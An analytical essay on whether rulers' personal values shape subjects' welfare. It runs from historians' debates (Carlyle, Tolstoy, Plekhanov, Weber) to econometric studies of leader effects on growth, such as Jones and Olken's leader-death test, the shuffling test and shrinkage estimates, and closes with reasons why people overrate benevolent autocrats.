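# How much a ruler's personal values shape the welfare of subjects

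## The question and the distinctions it needs

How far differences in what rulers want explain differences in how well their subjects live is a question for history, economics, political science and philosophy. Historians were the first to argue about it, disputing whether individuals influence events at all. Economists have since tested part of the question statistically by checking whether a country's growth changes when its leader does. Philosophers have long discussed the extreme case of a wise and kind ruler whose decisions nobody can overrule.

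### Do individuals make history?

The Scottish essayist Carlyle, in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, a set of lectures from 1840, held that world history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". He knew the objection that the age produced a man like Luther and did everything through him. He replied that some ages had badly needed a great man and gone to ruin because none came. He compared ordinary times to dry fuel and the great man to lightning. This argument is better than its tone suggests, because it compares ages that had the same need but differed in whether a great man came. But Carlyle gave no way to recognise an age that needed a great man except by its collapse, so any collapse can be blamed on a missing hero. He was also inconsistent, since he put hunger and oppression first among the causes of the French Revolution, according to Times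 Higher Education's *Masters or slaves of their time?*.

Tolstoy is the most famous defender of the opposite view, in *War and Peace* (1869), his novel about Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Because the war needed millions of men to fire the guns and haul the provisions, he concluded that the real power lay with them. He considered one French corporal's willingness to serve a second term as much a cause of the war as Napoleon's refusal to withdraw beyond the Vistula. "A king is history's slave", he wrote, and great men are labels for events. But he grants in the same passage that there would have been no war if Napoleon had not taken offence and ordered the advance. A corporal's refusal would have prevented the war only if many others had also refused, while Napoleon could have prevented it by changing his own mind. That difference is enough to support the claim that it matters who rules. Tolstoy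 is still right that a ruler's will reaches subjects only through other people who go along with it.

Grouping Marx with Tolstoy, as writers often do, is too simple. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), which explains how Napoleon's nephew seized power in France in a coup in December 1851, Marx wrote that men make their own history, but under circumstances they did not choose. In a preface of 1869, he faulted two rival accounts. Victor Hugo had treated the coup as one man's violent act and so made the man look great, while Proudhon had treated it as the product of earlier history and ended up excusing him. Marx's own explanation was that class struggle allowed "a grotesque mediocrity" to play a hero's part. This explains how an unremarkable person comes to hold power but leaves fairly open what difference the person makes afterwards. A reviewer in Inside Story even places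 Marx in the middle of the debate.

The Russian Marxist Plekhanov took up that open part in an 1898 essay. During the Seven Years' War, Louis XV's favourite, Madame de Pompadour, kept the incompetent general Soubise in his post, and France went on to lose its best colonies. Nothing in the development of French society required a king with Louis's weakness for women. But the same weakness in the king's cook would have had no historical significance. Plekhanov concluded that character counts "only where, when, and to the extent that social relations permit".

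Plekhanov also thought that people overrate the individuals who do rise to power. He argued that if a bullet had killed Bonaparte early on, some other general would have restored order in France. Napoleon looks irreplaceable partly because he kept others from showing what they could do in his place. Plekhanov allowed that the substitute might have been more peaceful and might not have roused all Europe against himself, but still judged that France's internal life would have come out much the same. He may have been right, but a more peaceful emperor would have mattered a great deal to the people who died in Napoleon's wars. The size of a ruler's influence depends on which outcome is measured, and Plekhanov was considering the long-run direction of a society, where one person's influence is least likely to show.

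The German sociologist Max Weber framed the dispute more usefully by asking what constrains a ruler. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept authority. Under legal authority, they obey an office and its rules. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief who must also follow custom. Under charismatic authority, they obey a person they believe has exceptional gifts. Charismatic authority is "foreign to all rules", which makes it a revolutionary force. How much room rulers have to act on their personal values therefore depends on the kind of authority they hold.

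Weber's best example of an obstacle to a ruler's will was the ruler's own officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and according to Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, the officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. An absolute monarch learns about the country only from the bureaucracy, and may therefore have less control over it than a constitutional king, who can check the experts against public criticism. Weber saw limits to this obstruction. A ruler with many people waiting for promotion can replace awkward officials, and only officials from a class the ruler needs can block the ruler's will permanently. A trained bureaucracy will also work for anyone who gains control of it, including an occupying enemy, and could greatly increase that person's power.

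Few people now defend either extreme. The historian Service, in *Behind Every Great Man*, thinks it would be hard to find a reputable historian who still believes Carlyle's theory. The economists Jones and Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), used leaders' deaths in office to test whether growth depends on who leads. They place their results closest to Weber's view that leaders matter where other institutions are weak.

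### One famine, five explanations

The claim that it matters who rules is still ambiguous, as an invented case shows. The harvest fails in a kingdom's northern province. The royal granaries in the south hold enough to feed the north until spring, but no grain arrives. A hundred thousand people die, and the survivors blame the ruler.

Suppose the north is starving and no grain from the ruler's granaries reaches it. The cause may be the ruler's values, meaning what the ruler wants for its own sake, including how much weight subjects' welfare gets. For example, the ruler might know everything and have the carts ready, but prefer to sell the grain abroad to pay for a palace. Another ruler might badly want to save the north but lack the ability, so that the carts set out without fodder for the oxen and stop halfway. A ruler who is just as kind and quite competent might hold false beliefs, such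 as that the reports must be exaggerated because governors always plead poverty at tax time, and that free grain ruins farmers and brings a worse famine next year. The cause may also be the ruler's incentives, if the ruler would like to help but knows that the palace guard eats from the same granaries and will overthrow anyone who cuts its ration. Or the cause may be circumstances, if snow closed the only pass in November and no ruler could have got a cart through.

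A different ruler would change nothing in the case of the snow and probably little in the case of the guard, since the successor would face the same guard. But a successor who cared enough about the north might risk the throne for it. Incentives work only on someone who wants what they offer, so values always play some part. In the other three cases, a new ruler could have saved a hundred thousand lives, but a difference in values would have been the reason in only one of them.

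A leader effect is the part of a country's outcome that would have differed if someone else had ruled there at the same time. It is the effect of who rules, so it combines the ruler's values, ability and beliefs. Jones and Olken's statistical model has a single term for all of these, "leader quality", which would take the same value for an incompetent ruler and a corrupt one who did equal damage to growth. Older writers did not separate these traits either. Carlyle's great man is "wise and good enough" to save his age, and Plekhanov's Louis XV lacks both "the ability and desire to serve society". Jones (2008), in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, hopes for institutions that attract "well-intentioned, capable" planners to office. Good intentions and capability may go together, but that needs evidence.

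Finding no leader effect also does not prove that leaders have none. Jones and Olken note that if successive leaders are much alike, their tests will detect nothing even where leaders affect growth. If only ruthless people ever won a country's throne, their ruthlessness might badly harm subjects in every reign, but comparing each ruler with the next would not reveal it.

The five explanations also overlap. A ruler who doesn't care about the north is less likely to send a trusted inspector there, and so knows less about it. Some ignorance and some incompetence therefore result from indifference, and I know of no formula for dividing the blame. Evidence about the particular decision helps, such as which reports reached the palace, or whether the grain moved once the guard was no longer a threat.

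### What welfare means, and why studies measure growth

Subjects' welfare means their income, health, safety from violence, liberty and satisfaction with life. These don't always improve together, since a country can grow richer while its police torture people. Most statistical studies of leaders nevertheless measure only income, usually as yearly growth per person.

One reason is that the Penn World Tables, a database of national incomes, allowed Jones and Olken to study 130 countries over the second half of the twentieth century. Nothing comparable exists for life satisfaction over that period, and people in a police state may not tell an interviewer how they feel. The other reason is that growth varies sharply over time, while life expectancy and literacy mostly change slowly. Jones cites a correlation of only 0.3 between a country's average growth in one decade and in the next. A change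 of leader might explain these swings, which geography cannot.

Growth is a poor proxy for the rest of welfare. Average income doesn't show who gets the money, and a ruler can imprison or kill a small minority with little effect on national income. Governments also supply many of the figures used to measure growth. Jones and Olken point out that growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence, because a leader may change many policies without affecting the whole economy. A ruler with no visible effect on growth may still greatly affect whether people live in fear.

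### Autocrats and their constraints

An autocrat is a ruler who does not face competitive elections that could remove them from office. The term covers kings, generals, party secretaries, and presidents who hold elections they cannot lose. It applies whether the ruler is cruel or kind.

Constraints on a ruler are the parliaments, courts, parties, armies, rivals or subjects that can block or punish what the ruler does. Even autocrats have them, as Frederick had his officials and the ruler in the invented famine had the palace guard. Constraints do not always work in subjects' favour, as the guard shows.

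Researchers often measure political institutions with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most complete autocracy to +10 for the most complete democracy. Coders score each country for each year, judging how it chooses its chief executive, how far other bodies limit that executive, and how freely people can compete for political influence. By convention, −6 and below counts as autocracy and +6 and above as democracy. Because the score describes institutions, a country can score −7 under a gentle ruler or a murderous one. A ruler who chooses to consult parliament can also look to a coder much like one whom parliament compels, which is an important weakness for this question.

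Personalist rule is autocracy in which one person, rather than a party, army or royal family, controls appointments and policy. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, claimed this kind of control when he said the country had a number one but no number two, three or four. Testing such a claim requires finding out who actually hires and fires the ministers and generals. The Polity score alone is not enough, because rule by a committee and rule by one person can receive the same score.

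### Two comparisons that would settle the matter

Suppose an experimenter could put different rulers in the same position, with the same army, treasury and harvests. Any difference in how subjects fared would then come from the rulers themselves. To isolate the effect of values, the experimenter would also have to pick rulers of equal ability and similar beliefs who wanted different things. Plekhanov ran a similar thought experiment when he imagined another general in Bonaparte's place, but he did not match the two men on ability and beliefs.

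The second experiment would move one ruler from a position with many constraints to one with few. The ruler's values and ability would stay the same, so a change in how subjects fared would come from the position. Plekhanov's cook is an example of this kind. If the ruler behaved well under constraint and badly without it, that would not make values unimportant, because the constraints would explain the good conduct and values might well explain the bad.

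History offers only rough versions of either comparison. A leader's natural death changes the ruler at a more or less random moment, but nobody picks the successor at random. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium while he ruled the Congo without a parliament, but the two populations also differed, and so did his regard for them. Power may also change the person who holds it, so the same ruler may have somewhat different values in the second position.

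## Testing whether the identity of the ruler changes growth

Comparing a country's growth under one ruler with its growth under the next is an unreliable test of whether rulers matter, because growth also affects who stays in power. Jones and Olken cite evidence that American incumbents are much more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and that fast growth makes coups less likely. A ruler may therefore have both a good record and a long reign because the economy happened to do well.

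*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) uses an imaginary case in which all leaders are identical to show how comparing long-serving and short-serving leaders can mislead. Growth in each term is good or bad by chance, with equal probability. Voters remove any leader whose first term was bad, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Every one-term leader therefore has a bad record, while two-term leaders have good growth in three quarters of their terms, since their first term was always good and their second was good half the time. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the two-term leaders were far better.

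Chance can make leaders seem to affect growth even where growth has no influence on who governs. Berry and Fowler collected employment figures for large American cities and shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served, which credited many mayors with years when someone else was in office. The shuffled mayors still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment growth. Some cities grow faster than others, and good and bad years tend to come in runs, so almost any way of dividing a city's history into blocks of years will produce blocks with different growth rates.

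### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken studied changes of ruler caused by death from illness or accident, because their timing had nothing to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders they listed in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to events in the country. Most of the other 77 died of illness, most often heart disease. Others died in accidents, including Australia's Harold Holt, who drowned while skin-diving, and Sri Lanka's Don Stephen Senanayake, who was thrown from a horse. Growth figures were available for the years around 62 of these deaths, but five came too soon after another leader's death to be studied separately, which left 57.

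For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They did not use the ruler's whole reign because only its end was random. A ruler who came to power in an economic crisis, for instance, would start with bad years. They also adjusted for years in which the whole world did well or badly. To check the method, they tested whether growth in the previous year predicted leaders' deaths, and it didn't.

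Growth changed sharply after some of the 57 deaths and hardly at all after many others. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after a plane crash killed him in 1986. One such reversal could easily be a coincidence, so the test is whether the changes after all 57 deaths, taken together, were larger than the usual changes in these countries' growth.

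Their statistic J answers this. For each death, take the change in growth and square it, so that rises and falls both count. Divide the result by the squared change that the country's ordinary fluctuations would produce on average. J is the mean of these ratios over all the deaths. If it makes no difference who rules, J should be about 1. If it does make a difference, J should be about

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

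Here T is the number of years in each window, which is 5, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, a measure of how widely growth varies around its average. In these countries σ was about 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Yearly growth rises by θ when leader quality, which covers values, ability and beliefs, rises by one standard deviation. The correlation between a leader's quality and their successor's is ρ. It is 1 if successors always match their predecessors, and 0 if they resemble them no more than any other leader would.

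The formula comes from adding two sources of variation. Averaging over T years reduces the variance of ordinary fluctuations from σ² to σ²/T, and the difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 2σ²/T. Replacing one leader with another adds 2θ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the total by 2σ²/T gives the expression above.

The 57 deaths gave a J of 1.312, so growth varied about 31 percent more around them than it normally would. Setting ρ to 0 and solving for θ gives

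θ = 0.06 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 0.015

A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. If two countries start equally rich, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other, with the better leader, grows by 3.5 percent, the second will be about 16 percent richer after 10 years and about 55 percent richer after 30. The 30-year figure assumes that the effect continues at full strength, but few rulers last that long and the estimate comes from five-year windows.

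### How far to trust the estimate

The evidence that J exceeds 1 is moderately strong. If leaders made no difference, a J this high would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.057). Jones and Olken also ran a second test that needs no assumptions about how growth fluctuates. They ranked the change in growth after each death among the changes in the same country at other times, and found that it fell near the top or bottom unusually often (p = 0.017). When they repeated both tests as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, neither test gave a significant result.

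A ruler's death might disturb the economy for a while even if the successor is just as good, for example by setting off a struggle over the succession. Leaving out another year or two after each death hardly changed J, although the evidence became weaker and the ranking test was no longer significant with two extra years removed. Berry and Fowler simulated economies in which all leaders were equal but every handover lowered growth, and a test modelled on Jones and Olken's often detected leader effects that did not exist. I think this simulation exaggerates the problem, because its version of the test compares single years and includes the year of the handover, which Jones and Olken leave out. Disruption should also lower growth on average, but the average change across the 57 deaths was only −0.10 points a year, as rises and falls in growth largely offset each other.

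The size of the estimated effect also depends on how closely successors resemble the rulers they replace, but no degree of resemblance would reduce it to zero. When Chiang Kai-shek died in Taiwan in 1975, his son succeeded him. If such heirs were similar enough to their predecessors to make ρ 0.5, the same J would imply a θ of about 2.1 points. At the opposite extreme, if every good leader were followed by an equally bad one and vice versa, θ would still be about 1 point.

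The leaders who died in office were also 8 years older than the typical leader in power, and some had probably lost much of their influence. Jones and Olken count Deng Xiaoping as China's ruler until he died in 1997, years after he had given up his last official post. Comparing a weakened ruler with his successor could understate the effect the ruler had when he was more powerful. It could also overstate the usual difference between rulers if old age had made many of them unusually bad. But neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth rose or fell after his death.

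*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) also found that leaders matter for growth. It used a larger sample, with data on more than 1,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004 and an expanded set of departures due to natural death or terminal illness.

### Do autocrats matter more?

If constraints limit what rulers can do, replacing an autocrat should affect growth more than replacing a democrat. Jones and Olken grouped leaders' deaths by the country's Polity score in the year before each death. They counted any score of 0 or below as autocracy, which includes many mixed regimes that the usual cut-off of −6 excludes. The 29 deaths of autocrats gave a J of 1.621, which implies that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes yearly growth by about 2.1 percentage points. The 22 deaths of democrats gave a J of 1.000, so growth changed no more after them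 than at other times.

Differences among the autocrats fit the same explanation. The effect was very clear for the nine who ruled without political parties, and undetectable for the fifteen whose countries had parties. It was also much stronger in countries without a legislature. Autocrats who had seized power seemed to matter somewhat more than those who had gained power by other means, but the evidence for this was less conclusive.

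The poorest third of countries showed no leader effect, even though most of the leaders who died there were autocrats. Jones and Olken suggest that weak or failed states may have limited what those rulers could do. This is a sensible guess, but it is based on only 15 deaths. A ruler whom nobody can block may still lack officials who can build roads or collect taxes, and so have little influence over growth.

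Economic growth changed more after the deaths of autocrats than after the deaths of democratic leaders, but it could change in either direction. Jones and Olken wrote in a December 2003 draft that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies. The published figures show an average rise of only 0.4 percentage points a year after autocrats died and a fall of 0.5 after democratic leaders died, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

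Jones and Olken also looked for the policies behind these changes. Inflation changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did, which suggests that autocrats often control monetary policy themselves. They found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. Wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths might be too small to show an effect on them, even if rulers often decide whether to fight.

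The contrast between autocrats and democrats is weaker than it looks, partly because there were so few deaths. If replacing a democrat disturbed growth as much as replacing an autocrat, with a true J of 1.62, a test on 22 deaths at the usual 5 percent threshold would still miss the effect about half the time. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, likewise warn that the lack of a detected effect for democrats may only reflect the small sample.

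A more serious problem is that the growth figures changed when the data were revised. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared two successive versions of the Penn World Tables, the older of which Jones and Olken had used. Among 40 African countries, Equatorial Guinea had the slowest growth between 1975 and 1999 in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one. Across all countries, the difference between the two versions' annual growth figures had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, nearly as much as growth itself varies from year to year.

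Johnson and colleagues then repeated the main tests on the newer figures, using only deaths that both versions covered. The overall leader effect weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.054 to 0.093. The split by regime reversed. For autocrats the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.20, so the effect was no longer detectable, while for democrats it fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Dropping the countries with the worst data did not restore the original pattern. The researchers note that the newer figures are not necessarily more accurate, but the finding is not firm if it depends on which of two similar databases is used. Johnson and colleagues did not rerun the comparisons by party and legislature, which rest on even fewer deaths.

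Easterly and Pennings had the same difficulty with a different method, which uses the growth records of all leaders, not only those who died, to estimate how widely leader effects vary. With one later version of the database, the estimated standard deviation was about 1 point for both autocrats and democrats. With another, it was 1.5 points for autocrats and 1 for democrats, but a different standard estimator brought the autocrats' figure close to zero. Growth varies more under autocrats, but much of the extra variation comes from short-run noise and from differences between countries.

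### Shuffling the rulers

Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader. Using growth figures from 1876 to 2010, they calculated r², the share of the variation in growth that the leaders' averages appeared to explain. As the example of the mayors showed, r² means little by itself, so they shuffled the order of leaders within each country 1,000 times, keeping the length of each leader's term, and recalculated r² each time.

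A country might have one leader for two years and another for the third. The only other possible order puts the second leader in the first year and the first leader in the next two. If the leaders affect growth differently, growth in the first two years should be more similar to each other than to growth in the third, and the true order should fit the data better. If growth is only noise, or if good and bad years come in runs for reasons unrelated to leaders, either order is equally likely to fit better. If the true order tends to fit better across many countries and leaders, that is evidence that growth tends to change when leaders do.

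The true order did fit better. It gave an r² of 0.275, against an average of 0.244 for the shuffled orders, and only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles matched or beat it. Berry and Fowler also divided the countries by their political history:

| Countries | Number | r², true order | Average r², shuffled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocracies | 29 | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.053 |
| Always democracies | 35 | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.506 |
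| Changed between the two | 89 | 0.278 | 0.240 | 0.006 |

The shuffled figures show that chance accounts for all of the growth that leaders appear to explain in democracies, even though that share is far larger than in autocracies. This supports Jones and Olken's original split between the two, using a different source of growth data. Berry and Fowler point out that elections may produce leaders of similar quality, so that replacing one with another changes little even if a good leader can do as much in a democracy as in an autocracy. The result for countries that changed regime is harder to interpret because a new leader there often arrived together with new institutions, and the test would attribute the effects of both to the leader.

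This method uses all changes of leader, so it brings back the problem that growth affects who stays in power. Berry and Fowler found that this link is weak. About 19 percent of leaders leave office in a given year, and that share falls by 2.4 percentage points when growth in the previous year was one standard deviation higher. The effect is even smaller in autocracies. When they simulated leaders who had no effect on growth but lost office at these rates, the test wrongly detected an effect 5.5 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent.

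Those simulations leave out events that both remove a ruler and change growth. When communism collapsed in eastern Europe, rulers fell and economies shrank at about the same time, for reasons that went well beyond any one leader. Such a coincidence would look like a leader effect in the shuffling test. Studying deaths from illness avoids this problem, but there are few such deaths. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, it is some evidence for leader effects that both find them, and at a similar size.

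### How much of growth do rulers explain?

Real leader effects raise r² for the shuffled orders as well as the true one, so the gap of 0.031 between them understates the share of growth that leaders explain. Berry and Fowler therefore simulated data with leader effects of known size to find which size would produce such a gap. They concluded that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries.

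That percentage is easy to misread because shares of variation normally refer to variance, the square of the standard deviation. In describing the simulations, they say that leader effects one ninth as large as the random noise explain one tenth of the variation. This is true if the two standard deviations are simply added, since 1/9 divided by 1 + 1/9 is 1/10. As a share of variance, the same effects explain 1/82 of the total, or about 1 percent.

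If Berry and Fowler calculated the 24 percent in the same way, the standard deviation of leader effects is about 0.32 times that of the noise, and leaders account for about 9 percent of the variance (0.32 squared is 0.10, and 0.10 divided by 1.10 is 0.09). This is closer to the roughly 6 percent implied by Jones and Olken's estimate (1.5 points squared divided by 6 points squared). Although 9 percent is less than 24 percent, the correction raises the estimated effect of leaders on growth. Berry and Fowler multiplied 24 percent by the 6-point standard deviation of growth to get about 1.5 points a year, and the corrected calculation gives about 1.8.

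A share of 6 to 9 percent is compatible with the large income differences calculated earlier. In any one year, harvests, export prices and errors in the statistics outweigh the ruler's contribution. That contribution accumulates over a long reign as much of the noise cancels out.

### Other offices and earlier centuries

The same test detects effects on some outcomes but not others. Berry and Fowler found no evidence that American state governors affect income or employment, but they found that governors do affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Controlling for the governor's party barely changed the results for public finance and crime. Governors cannot control the money supply or close their states' borders to trade, so it isn't surprising that the effects appear in matters closer to their own powers.

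Rulers before the modern era may have had little influence on growth for a similar reason. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied the shuffling test to European and English monarchs and ministers and found no evidence of substantial effects on economic growth. Historical growth figures are rough, which makes any effect hard to see, but these governments also had few means of raising productivity. Roman emperors, however, clearly affected whether the empire expanded or contracted, especially through defence, which could matter more to people near the frontier than a percentage point of growth.

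## Telling a good ruler from a lucky one

Evidence that rulers affect growth in general does not show which rulers helped and which did harm. This matters because foreign donors sometimes support a repressive autocrat because the economy is doing well, which makes sense only if the autocrat is responsible for the growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions to growth of individual national leaders since 1950 and could distinguish very few of them from an average leader.

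Their method comes from research on schoolteachers. If a teacher's pupils do well in a test, the teacher may be good or may have had a bright class that year. The fewer classes the teacher has taught, the harder it is to tell which. National leaders are harder to judge than teachers, because most hold office for only a few years and almost all lead only one country.

### Leader, country and luck

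Easterly and Pennings first adjust each country's growth for the average in its region that year, so that a leader gets no blame for a slump across all of Latin America. They treat what remains as the sum of three parts:

growth = leader effect + country effect + noise

The leader effect is the same in every year of a leader's rule. The country effect covers lasting conditions such as geography, culture and institutions. Noise is everything that changes from year to year, including luck and errors in the statistics. The estimated standard deviations are 1.33 percentage points for leaders, 0.65 for countries and 4.58 for noise. Squaring these gives variances of 1.77, 0.42 and 20.98, so leaders account for about 8 percent of the total variance. That is within the 6 to 9 percent implied by the studies of leaders' deaths and of shuffled leaders.

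Averaging over a longer reign reduces the noise, but only slowly. In autocracies, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.99 points in a single year and about 2.2 points in a five-year average. The standard deviation of leader effects is only 1.35 points.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards the average in proportion to how unreliable it is. The estimated leader effect is

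ψ × (average growth under this leader − γ × average growth under the country's other leaders)

The second term allows for the country effect. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when growth under the other leaders is a better guide to the country's lasting conditions. The shrinkage factor ψ is the fraction of a leader's apparent lead that survives:

ψ = σμ² / (σμ² + σc²(1 − γ) + σε²/T)

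Here σμ, σc and σε are the standard deviations of leader effects, country effects and noise, and T is the leader's years in office. The top of the fraction is the variance due to leaders, and the bottom adds the variance from the other two sources.

For autocracies σc is 0.72. With γ set at 0.5 for illustration, ψ is about 0.26 after five years in office and about 0.63 after thirty. Suppose growth under an autocrat is 4 percentage points a year above the comparison. After five years, the best estimate of the autocrat's own contribution is about 1 point, with a 95 percent range from −1.2 to 3.3. After thirty years, the estimate is 2.5 points, with a range from 0.9 to 4.1. For the range to exclude zero, the lead would have to be almost 9 points a year after five years, or about 2.6 after thirty.

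Easterly and Pennings also simulated growth in a world where leaders' true effects were known. The usual method, which judges leaders by average growth during their time in office, gave a typical error of 3.22 points. Ignoring their records and assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.50. Shrinkage, the best available method of this kind, reduced the error modestly further, to 1.28.

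### The few who stand out

Of 646 leaders with at least three years in office and complete growth figures, only 44 had an estimated effect distinguishable from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. The model assumes that leaders matter, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that they do. If the model is right, each of the 44 estimates has at least a 97.5 percent chance of having the correct sign, so few are false alarms. Most leaders' records are not clear enough to distinguish their effect from zero. If the noise in growth had been 1 point a year instead of 5, about 40 percent of leaders would have had a distinguishable effect.

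Established democracies supplied 27 percent of the leaders but 36 percent (16 of 44) of those who stood out, so autocrats were not overrepresented. Leader effects appear to vary somewhat more in autocracies, but noise there is almost twice as large and hides them. The comparison is rough because the "autocracies" include every country whose Polity score averaged 7.5 or less over the period, which puts elected prime ministers such as Andreas Papandreou of Greece and Ferenc Gyurcsány of Hungary in the same group as Idi Amin.

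Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks first on the list, with an estimated contribution of 3.25 percentage points a year out of raw growth of 9.6 percent. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Park Chung Hee of South Korea also have clearly positive effects. Deng Xiaoping of China ranks only 186th, and his estimated effect is not distinguishable from zero, because China's growth was very noisy and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower ranks among the worst, partly because the method compares the United States with western Europe at a time when western Europe was growing fast after the war.

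Random variation in growth can hide a ruler's effect even when the economy collapses. Haiti's economy shrank by almost 10 percent a year under General Raoul Cédras, who took power in a coup in 1991, and his effect is the most negative on the list. Chad's economy shrank faster, by 16 percent a year, under Goukouni Oueddei, but growth in Chad was so erratic that his effect is not distinguishable from zero.

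A place on the list does not prove that the leader caused the result. International sanctions after Cédras's coup crippled Haiti's economy, though he could have avoided them by not seizing power. Emílio Médici of Brazil has a strongly positive estimated effect, but many people credit the boom to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. The model does not include ministers, so their work counts toward the leader's effect. Which leaders make the list also depends on the growth database. Using an older version of the Penn World Tables cuts the share of leaders who stand out from 6.8 to 3.7 percent. In their earlier draft, Easterly and Pennings found only a few autocrats, including Khama and Médici, whose good records held up across databases.

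### Are good autocrats rarer than bad ones?

In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to count autocrats with unusually good or bad growth records. They called an autocrat growth-positive if growth under that ruler was significantly above a benchmark, and growth-negative if it was significantly below. Chance alone would put 2.5 percent of autocrats in each group. Of the 661 autocrats, 6.8 percent were growth-negative, clearly more than chance would produce, but the 3.3 percent who were growth-positive could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

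This result is compatible with the model above, which has equal numbers of good and bad leaders, even though it looks like evidence that autocrats can do harm but not good. The two use different benchmarks. Easterly and Pennings compare leaders with others in the same country and region, so their leader effects centre on zero by construction. Rizio and Skali's basic test makes no such adjustment. Only autocrats have their own terms in its equation, so it in effect compares them with average growth in democracies. Growth under the average autocrat was 0.8 points a year lower.

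If autocrats are spread symmetrically around a centre below the benchmark, more of them fall below the benchmark than above it. A bell curve reproduces both of Rizio and Skali's percentages if its centre is 0.2 standard errors below the benchmark and its spread is 18 percent wider than chance would produce. With the centre moved back to the benchmark, about 4.8 percent would fall into each group. Slower average growth in autocracies could therefore explain the entire asymmetry, even if bad autocrats are no more common than good ones by autocracies' own standards. The extra spread may not reflect the rulers either, because the test assumes the same amount of noise in every country, and autocracies have more noise than average.

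Autocracies still do worse than democracies on average, which matters to anyone thinking of exchanging a democracy for an autocrat. The gap might reflect poverty or weak institutions that would hold back any ruler. It might also mean that autocracies regularly bring bad rulers to power. Easterly and Pennings could not detect such a pattern, because their method attributes the effect of a country's steady supply of bad leaders to the country rather than to the leaders.

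Rizio and Skali also compared growth just before and just after these autocrats took power. They found no significant change when growth-positive autocrats arrived, and concluded that such rulers were mostly "riding the wave" of earlier success. That conclusion is too strong, because their test could easily miss a large improvement. They estimated that growth rose by 3 to 6 points, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points. Growth fell by 6.5 to 9.6 points when growth-negative autocrats arrived, but part of that fall results from the researchers having selected these rulers for the low growth that followed.

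The pattern was similar for public spending, which a ruler controls more directly. Education spending was unusually high under 3.8 percent of autocrats, about what chance would produce, and unusually low under 9.3 percent. Rizio and Skali acknowledge that motives cannot be inferred from any of these figures. An autocrat who promotes growth out of concern for subjects may have the same record as one who wants more to tax.

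### Why people believe in benevolent autocrats

In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) tried to explain why the idea of benevolent autocracy remains popular when the evidence for it is so thin. He counts fast growth as a benevolent outcome, which conflates motive with result. It is clearer to call autocrats developmental if living standards rose fast under them, whatever their motives, and benevolent if they give their subjects' welfare real weight for its own sake, whatever the results. In these terms, Easterly mainly explains why people overestimate how often autocracy produces developmental autocrats.

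One mistake is to confuse the chance that a successful country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy succeeds. Easterly sorted developing countries by their growth per person from 1960 to 2008, counting more than 4 percent a year as a big success and less than −0.5 percent as a big failure:

| | Big failure | In between | Big success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

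Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, but this is weak evidence for autocracy because most of the countries were autocracies. About 10 percent of the autocracies (9 of 89) were big successes, compared with about 8 percent of the democracies (1 of 13). All ten big failures were also autocracies, so judging autocracy by its share of the failures would make it look terrible.

People rarely draw that second conclusion, and Easterly thinks this is partly because they hear much less about the failures. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Between 1960 and 2008 the New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles on each highly successful autocracy and about 5,700 on each failed one. China's size and importance explain some of this gap, but people who learn about autocracy from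 the news will still have seen far more of the successes.

People also tend to credit or blame whoever is in charge. In one experiment that Easterly describes, groups had to coordinate their choices, and the experimenters picked each group's leader at random. Group size determined how well each group did, but observers attributed the difference to the leaders. Voters make a similar mistake when they punish the governor of an oil-producing American state for a fall in the price of oil.

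A run of good years can make a ruler look exceptional and lead people to expect the run to continue. Observers called Chile under Augusto Pinochet a growth miracle for 1977–81 and again for 1984–89, but its economy contracted severely in between. Easterly found that only about 35 percent of a country's unusual growth in the five years after a leader's death carried over into the next five. He inferred that leader effects fade quickly, but the figure does not show this. Easterly and Pennings's later estimates imply that about 34 percent would carry over even if the same leader stayed and the leader effect never faded, because the noise in the first five years would not repeat.

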